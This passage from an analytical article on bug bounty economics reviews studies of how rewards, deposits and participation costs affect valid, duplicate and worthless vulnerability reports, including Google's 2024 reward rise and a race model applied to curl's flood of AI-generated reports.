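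Cantina is well placed to measure the effect of deposits, because it has hosted programmes with and without them. The bounty for its own websites, which opened in July 2024 with a top reward of 5,000 USD, required no deposit and drew 287 reports. Monthly counts of valid and rejected reports, like those Wordfence publishes, would show what changed when comparable programmes began requiring deposits.

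## What economic studies say about rewards and restrictions

The evidence on rewards is better than the evidence on deposits and limits. Some economists have measured how many valid reports a higher reward brings, and others have modelled how reporters respond when a programme makes reporting harder. But none of them measured how rewards affect the number of worthless reports, which is what curl most wanted to know.

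### What Google got for higher rewards

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty, which covers its websites and online services. The rewards had not changed much since 2013. The top reward rose from 31,337 to 101,010 USD, while rewards for the least important products hardly changed. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), all affiliated with Google, used the company's internal records to study the effect in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*.

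The study covers bugs that Google's reviewers classified as vulnerabilities between January 2023 and December 2024. After merging duplicates, it counts 957 bugs from 487 people, although its monthly averages imply 927 bugs. It excludes findings from grants and live events, which Google often aims at top researchers. For comparison, it uses two Google bounties whose posted rewards had stayed the same. One was the open-source programme that Google paused in October 2026.

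Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. The number of bugs per month rose by 36.6% and the average payment by 177%, so the elasticity was about 0.21 (36.6 ÷ 177). Doubling the average payment would bring roughly a fifth more bugs.

| Bugs found | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity |
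|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vulnerabilities | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 |
| High or Critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 124% | 7.24 |

Reviewers label reports of exceptional quality "high merit". Tier 0 covers Google's most sensitive domains and flaws with global impact. The approximate values in the Tier 0 row are inferred from the paper's other figures.

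The very high Tier 0 elasticity rests on few bugs, about six in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. Google's new reward table also added a separate column for Tier 0, so some of the rise may come from how reviewers labelled bugs. The high-merit estimate is uncertain too, with an interval from 0.36 to 5.39. The number of severe bugs responded hardly more than the total did, so higher rewards did not sharply increase every kind of bug Google might consider valuable.

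To test whether the reward caused the change, Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, then looked for a jump between the two lines at that point. The estimated jump was 10 a month for all bugs together, but the uncertainty ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. The jump for Tier 0 was clearer, at 2.3 a month. Difficult flaws can take months to find, and this method suits sudden changes, so it could easily miss a real effect that built up slowly.

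Google also opened a separate bounty for its Cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted people. When the researchers removed all Cloud bugs from the data, the overall increase disappeared. The increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs remained, so they are more believable than the overall increase.

Most of the growth in these top categories came from people already in the programme. They found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs after the increase, while the share of all bugs in Tier 2, Google's ordinary applications, fell by half. The number of newcomers per month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that reporters fall into two groups. Professionals choose their targets partly by what they pay. Incidental reporters come across a bug while using a product or looking around as a hobby, and need only enough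 money to make writing it up worthwhile.

Google's extra bugs were expensive because the higher reward also went to people who would have reported anyway. Based on the monthly averages, its spending on ordinary reports rose from about 53,000 to 202,000 USD a month. If the reward caused the whole increase of 13 bugs a month, each additional bug cost about 11,500 USD, nearly three times the new average payment. Some of the extra spending went towards better bugs rather than additional ones.

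### HackerOne reporters and the size of the reward

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) gave the first academic estimate of this elasticity, between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme. HackerOne, where Ng worked, supplied the data, which contained more than 3,800 observations from August 2014 to January 2020. Each observation covered one programme in one month.

The study estimated how the number of valid reports depended on the average reward, the programme's age, the company's revenue and several other factors. In the main regression, the coefficient on the logarithm of the reward was 0.79, so doubling the reward added 0.79 × ln 2, or about 0.55, valid reports a month. That is about 14% of the four that the median programme received. A version that compared each programme only with itself over time gave a slightly smaller effect.

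A programme that receives four valid reports a month and pays the median reward of 367 USD for each would spend about 1,470 USD a month. Doubling the reward would raise that to about 3,340 USD and bring in roughly half a report more a month, at about 3,400 USD per additional report. Sridhar and Ng concluded that a small company can run a useful bounty without paying much, since many reporters want experience, reputation or the satisfaction of helping.

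They thought their estimate was probably too low, because they could not control for severity. The average reward each month depends on which bugs people found. If one severe flaw takes weeks to discover, that month can have a high average reward and few reports, which makes money look less effective than it is. The Google estimate has a similar weakness. Part of the 177% rise in average payments came from a better mix of bugs rather than higher prices for the same bugs. Average payments in the comparison programmes rose by 76% even though Google had not changed their posted rewards.

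The two studies agree that the total number of valid reports responds weakly to rewards, with elasticities of about 0.2 or less. They seem to conflict over the best findings, but the HackerOne data could not have shown the change at Google, where tier 0 bugs rose from about 1% of the total to about 7%. A regression on all valid reports would barely register a change in such a small group, even if the group grew tenfold.

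HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that newcomers cared least about the reward, because they wanted exposure, and that the best hackers cared most, because they had other offers. This was the managers' impression, not a regression result, but it matches the pattern at Google. A modest cut in rewards might therefore leave the number of valid reports almost unchanged while the hardest and most valuable findings go elsewhere. If Google noticed something similar, that could explain why, in October 2026, it restored part of the Chrome rewards it had cut.

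These findings cover only valid reports. Wang and colleagues counted confirmed bugs and left the raw reports, most of which produced none, for future work. Sridhar and Ng counted valid reports, but they mention that public programmes receive about ten times as many invalid ones as private programmes do, while engaging 3.5 times as many hackers. That suggests who may report can affect a programme's workload more than the size of its reward does. However, companies often make a programme public once the private version has gone well, so the two groups differ in other ways.

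### More reporters, mostly more duplicates

The Covid-19 pandemic was an unplanned test of what happens when many more people start looking for bugs. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) uses Bugcrowd's records for March to May of each year from 2017 to 2021. In spring 2020, many people had lost their jobs or been sent home. The number of reporters on the platform rose sharply, while the number of programmes grew only a little.

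Valid reports increased greatly during the pandemic, but most of the increase was duplicates, which normally earn nothing. The share of valid reports that earned money fell from between 36 and 37% in 2019 to 16% in spring 2020, so the number of duplicates per paid report rose from about 1.7 to more than five.

The chance of being paid for reporting a real flaw fell from a little over one in three to one in six. That alone reduced the average payment per valid report by 55%, according to the researchers' summary for CEPR, a network of economists. Other changes in supply and demand had a further effect about half as large. By spring 2021 the share of valid reports that were paid had recovered, and the total number of reports had fallen well below its 2020 level.

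This happened because more people were examining nearly the same set of programmes and finding the same flaws. Zrahia and colleagues estimate that if enough new programmes had opened to keep the paid share at its usual level, the number of paid reports would have more than doubled. People had time to find more flaws, but too few companies were opening new programmes for them to search.

AI tools have probably had a similar but stronger effect, since the people who arrived in 2020 at least brought their own methods. A higher reward is poor value for a programme that gets as many duplicate reports as Wordfence's, because many of the extra reports would also be duplicates.

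### Why reporters send unchecked findings

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models why bounties attract so many invalid reports. At the time, these usually came from automated scanners. HackerOne had reported that, before it introduced new controls, 54% of its submissions were invalid.

In the model, a reporter spends t hours searching and finds F(t) possible flaws, of which a share φ are real. The reporter can then spend v hours checking them. Each hour is worth w to the reporter, and B is the reward for a valid report, so the reporter's payoff is

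B × φ × F(t) − w × (t + v)

Checking appears in this formula only as a cost, so the best choice is to set v to zero and send everything. If G(v) is the number of findings the reporter has checked, the programme receives

(1 − φ) × (F(t) − G(v))

invalid reports. A tool that finds candidates faster increases F. Unless the reporter checks more of them as well, the extra false ones all go to the programme.

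In the paper's main numerical example, a valid report is worth 10 to the organisation, each report costs 1 to process, and φ is 20%. The organisation does best with a reward of 2.07. It then processes five reports for each real flaw, which leaves 10 − 2.07 − 5 = 2.93 per flaw. If φ were 5%, like curl's confirmed rate in 2025, processing would cost 20 per real flaw, twice what the flaw was worth. The bounty would then not be worth running at any reward unless reporters began to check their findings.

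Laszka and colleagues compared three ways of making them do so. An organisation could require a minimum accuracy, as HackerOne's signal requirement does, or limit how many reports each person sends. They proposed a third policy, the validation reward, which pays more for valid reports but deducts a charge for each invalid one. The table shows how much each policy improved the organisation's result.

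| Policy | All reporters equally good at checking | Some reporters much slower at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on number of reports | 55% | 13% |
| Charge for each invalid report | 69% | 52% |

A minimum accuracy requirement worked about as well as a charge when everyone had the same ability. When abilities differed, the requirement forced slow checkers to put in the required effort or leave, whereas a charge let each person stop checking when the benefit of another hour no longer justified the effort. The limit on reports was the most fragile policy, because a limit slightly too low stopped people from looking for bugs and one slightly too high had no effect.

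The charge is much like a deposit that the programme keeps after every rejection. In the formula, reporters whose charges exceed their rewards have a negative payoff. In practice, someone with ten invalid reports and no valid ones has no reward to deduct the charges from and can leave without paying. To collect from that person, the programme needs the money in advance, which brings back all the payment problems that Stenberg wanted to avoid.

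The model also assumes that people can check their findings if they spend the time. That was reasonable for someone with scanner output and some training. But for a beginner who cannot tell a real flaw from a chatbot's convincing description of one, G(v) stays close to zero however large v is, and neither a charge nor a deposit would change that.

HackerOne reported in 2016 that the share of invalid reports had fallen from 54% to around 25% after it introduced signal requirements and rate limits. In March 2026, only about 25% of reports were valid. Whatever the controls achieved in 2016 did not last, although the comparison is rough because the company may have defined the terms differently in the two periods.

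Laszka and colleagues also warn, in a finding that matters for open-source projects, that even the better policies can backfire when the reward is low, because a reporter with little to gain will not accept much extra work or risk. In their model, a reporter with nothing to gain doesn't search at all. But the model gives no value to credit, so it cannot represent someone who reports a flaw in curl for the credit of a CVE.

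### A race between reporters and attackers

A restriction that keeps good reporters away may leave flaws for attackers to find. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, modelled this danger as a race between expert reporters and criminals to find the same severe flaws. The software company pays a reward if an expert finds the flaw first and suffers an attack if a criminal does. In the model, a higher reward makes experts search harder, so they win more often. However, the model did not include triage costs or rules that made reporting harder.

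In 2026, Oyama and colleagues represented deposits, identity checks, demands for proof and submission limits as one number, the participation cost. It applies only to reporters, because attackers can exploit a flaw without meeting any of these requirements.

The vendor first announces a reward. Experts then decide whether to take part. Finally, experts and attackers choose how hard to search. The table gives the symbols, changed slightly to match the formulas used earlier, and their values in the main example, which the researchers call the base calibration. The units are arbitrary.

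| Symbol | Meaning | Base value |
|---|---|---|
| n | number of expert reporters | set by their decisions |
| m | number of attackers | 10 |
| a | search effort of each expert | set by their decisions |
| K | chance that a severe flaw remains when the software is released | 0.5 |
| Pₑ, Pₐ | chance that a given expert, or a given attacker, finds it first | set by everyone's effort |
| B | reward for a severe flaw | 20.46 |
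| r | value of credit to the reporter | 10 |
| L | vendor's loss if an attacker finds the flaw first | 30 |
| f | participation cost | 0.1285, raised to 0.1750 |
| β | triage burden per unit of expert effort | varied from 0 to 0.80 |

An attacker who wins the race gains 96. With the base values, effort a costs an expert a². Experts keep joining until the next one would no longer gain by it, which gives the entry condition

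K × Pₑ × (B + r) − a² = f

The left side is an expert's expected reward and credit minus the cost of searching. It falls as more experts join, because they share the same chances. If the participation cost f rises, some experts leave until those who remain earn enough to cover it.

The vendor's expected cost is

C = K × (m × Pₐ × L + n × Pₑ × B) + β × n × a

This adds together the damage from attacks, the rewards and the cost of triage. The triage cost depends on the total effort of all the experts, n × a. Oyama and colleagues had to assume this relationship because the original race model did not include reports.

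### When a higher participation cost pays for itself

The researchers chose the two values of f so that the number of experts would fall from 25.81 to 8.79. (The model allows fractions of a person.) A 36% increase in the participation cost drives away two-thirds of the experts. Those who remain search harder, but not nearly enough to make up for the loss.

The next table breaks down the effect on the vendor. The published equations and results are enough to separate the damage from the rewards.

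| | Low participation cost | High participation cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of each expert | 0.358 | 0.418 | +0.060 |
| Total expert effort | 9.25 | 3.68 | −5.57 |
| Expected damage from attacks | 8.65 | 12.21 | +3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 4.45 | 2.07 | −2.38 |
| Vendor's cost without triage | 13.100 | 14.277 | +1.177 |
| Vendor's cost with β = 0.20 | 14.950 | 15.013 | +0.062 |

If triage costs nothing, the vendor saves 2.38 in rewards but loses 3.56 to additional attacks. With a triage burden of 0.20, it also saves 0.20 × 5.57, or 1.11, because the experts who left no longer send reports. That almost cancels the loss. The vendor breaks even when

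β = 1.177 ÷ 5.57 ≈ 0.211

Above this threshold, the participation cost saves the vendor money. Below it, the vendor spends less on rewards and triage, yet ends up worse off because of the attacks.

A platform that tightens its rules may not notice that fewer flaws are reaching the vendor. Each remaining expert's chance of being first rises from 1.69% to 2.30%, so success rates and average earnings per reporter improve. Bugcrowd or HackerOne could reasonably conclude from such figures that the rules were working.

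The threshold rises with the vendor's potential loss, from 0.118 if a successful attack costs the vendor 10 to 0.849 if it costs 100. A company with more to lose should therefore welcome rules that deter experts only if its triage burden is much heavier. Oyama and colleagues found a positive threshold in all 14 sets of values they tried, but in five of them the higher participation cost drove out every expert, so the comparison was between having a working bounty and not having one.

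The results so far assume the vendor keeps its reward at 20.46. They change if it adjusts the reward whenever the rules change. At a triage burden of 0.20, a higher participation cost raises the best reward from 17.34 to 19.67. The vendor keeps 42% of its experts, but its total cost still rises from 14.558 to 14.993. With the base values, a vendor that adjusts its reward never gains from a higher participation cost, whatever the triage burden.

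A vendor with too many reporters can lower its reward. This drives some of them away, as a participation cost would, but it also saves the vendor money, whereas a participation cost uses up reporters' time and benefits nobody directly. Once the triage burden passes about 0.302, the vendor's best reward is too low to attract anyone, and the bounty in effect closes.

### How far to trust the threshold

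A programme cannot measure its own β, because β combines the time each report takes with the number of reports that a unit of effort produces, and that unit is defined only within the model. The direction of the effects is therefore more useful than the figure of 0.211.

The damage also depends on how often attackers find flaws first. In the main example they find most of them first, but in reality attackers exploit only a few percent of the vulnerabilities that become public. When Oyama and colleagues assumed weaker attackers, who found between 5 and 50% of the flaws first, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. At a triage burden of 0.20, the participation cost then helps the vendor or, at worst, makes almost no difference.

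Reporters and attackers may not be looking for the same flaws. The paper cites research by RAND, an American research institute, on how often two parties independently find the same vulnerability. The rate was under 1% within 90 days but about 40% over 14 years. If an expert fails to report a flaw this month, an attacker will probably not have found it by next month, so a short restriction does less damage than a permanent one. These measurements predate AI tools, which may have made independent discovery much more common, as the large number of duplicate reports suggests.

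The model's most serious gap is that it includes nobody who sends worthless reports, the people whom the restrictions are meant to stop. Its triage term, β × n × a, grows with the effort of expert reporters. When the participation cost rises, this term falls only because experts have left, and the model omits the saving from getting rid of AI slop. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a model with a separate flow of spam is needed to settle the question.

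A rough version is easy to add. Let S be the cost of triaging worthless reports, and suppose a higher participation cost removes a share x of them. The vendor then gains if

x × S > 1.177 − 5.57 × β

With β at 0.20, the right side is the remaining loss of about 0.062. At the low participation cost, triage of the experts' reports costs 1.85. If triage of worthless reports costs another 1.85, the restriction only has to remove 3.4% of them for the vendor to break even. If triage of the experts' reports costs almost nothing, the restriction can justify the loss of experts only if worthless reports cost at least 1.177, and at that minimum it has to remove all of them.

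At curl in 2025 there were about 19 other reports for each confirmed vulnerability, so S was probably much larger than the cost of triaging the valid reports. A restriction that stopped even a modest share of the other reports could have been worthwhile despite also deterring some experts.

The rule determines how large x is and how many experts leave. A refundable deposit should keep many more experts than a fee of the same size, but f is a single number and doesn't capture this difference. Oyama and colleagues favour filters that remove worthless reports without deterring real reporters, and note that wrongly rejecting good reports is also a participation cost.

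The omission of spam also weakens the advice to lower the reward instead of restricting reporters. That advice assumes that the vendor can control the number of reports through the reward. In 2025 and 2026, reports multiplied at programmes that had not raised their rewards, and at curl they multiplied when there was no reward.

### What a reward of zero does

None of the measured elasticities applies to a project that stops paying altogether. Sridhar and Ng included only programmes that offered cash, and their formula uses the logarithm of the reward, which is undefined at zero. Google raised rewards that were already substantial. An elasticity of 0.2 implies that halving a reward would reduce a programme's valid reports by about 13%, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of removing the reward.

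The effect could be smaller or larger than such a calculation suggests. Many reporters evidently care more about experience and credit than about the size of the payment, and some would continue without pay. But the professionals Wang and colleagues describe, who look for bugs as a source of income, may stop considering unpaid projects altogether. Five people had earned most of curl's rewards, so their attitude to money mattered more to curl than the average reporter's.

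In the race model, with a reward of zero and the other base values unchanged, even a lone expert would gain only about 0.02 from taking part. That is much less than the lower participation cost of 0.1285, so no experts join. Attackers then find every severe flaw that remains, and the vendor's expected cost is K × L, or 0.5 × 30 = 15.

Keeping the reward at 20.46 costs the vendor 13.10 plus 9.25 × β. If the only alternative were no reward, the vendor should stop paying once β exceeds about 0.205. But a smaller reward is cheaper than either option until β reaches about 0.302. A vendor with a heavy triage burden should therefore reduce the reward rather than abolish it, unless the burden is so heavy that abolishing it is cheaper even though every expert leaves.

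Some reporters stayed with curl after it stopped paying. The entry condition offers one possible explanation, because an expert's decision depends only on B + r, the combined value of the reward and credit. In the main example, this sum is 30.46. If credit alone were worth that much, the same 25.81 experts would take part without any reward, and the vendor would save the 4.45 it used to spend on payments. A CVE in software with billions of installations adds more to a CV than one in a little-known program, and an AI company also gains publicity for its product. Lower search costs can also keep experts taking part without a reward, because less credit is needed to cover those costs.

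A little-known project should be more cautious about copying curl. It can offer reporters less recognition, so the bounty is a larger share of what they receive. Removing it could bring the project closer to the outcome in which no experts take part.

If a project has ended its reward and still receives too many reports, it cannot lower the reward any further. Oyama and colleagues found that a participation cost can then help even a vendor that always chooses its best reward. In their example, this happens once the triage burden exceeds about 0.229. The example assumes that an attack costs the vendor only 10 and that the original participation cost is so low that people join for credit alone. Many of curl's reports in 2026 fitted these conditions. The flaws were minor, reporting was free, and triage took up most of the maintainers' time.

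The warning from Laszka and colleagues still applies, though, because someone who earns only credit will put up with less inconvenience. A project without a reward should choose requirements that add very little work for a genuine finder, such as submitting a script the finder has already written to test the bug. A week's wait or a 100 USD deposit would be harder to justify when the project pays nothing.

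For any project that wants to judge such a change afterwards, Oyama and colleagues offer a simple test. The change certainly helped if

savings > L × drop in valid severe reports

The savings are the rewards and triage time the project no longer spends. The test assumes the worst case, in which attackers find every flaw that reporters no longer send in. If the savings are smaller than the right side, the change may still have helped, but the test can't confirm it. The project can count reports and hours from its own records, but it can't observe attacks nearly as well. In the main example, detecting the fall in reports with reasonable confidence would take about 13 events, while detecting the rise in successful attacks would take 112.

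Suppose a volunteer project saves 500 hours a year, worth 50,000 USD at 100 USD an hour, and receives one fewer report of a severe flaw. It passes the test if an exploited flaw would cost it less than 50,000 USD. Counting only its own losses, the project probably passes easily, because an attack on its users would bring the maintainers some bad publicity and a few unpleasant weeks. The users could lose many times 50,000 USD. Oyama and colleagues recognise that the vendor's loss understates the loss to society. The difference is especially large in unpaid open-source work, because the maintainers do nearly all the triage but suffer little of the damage.
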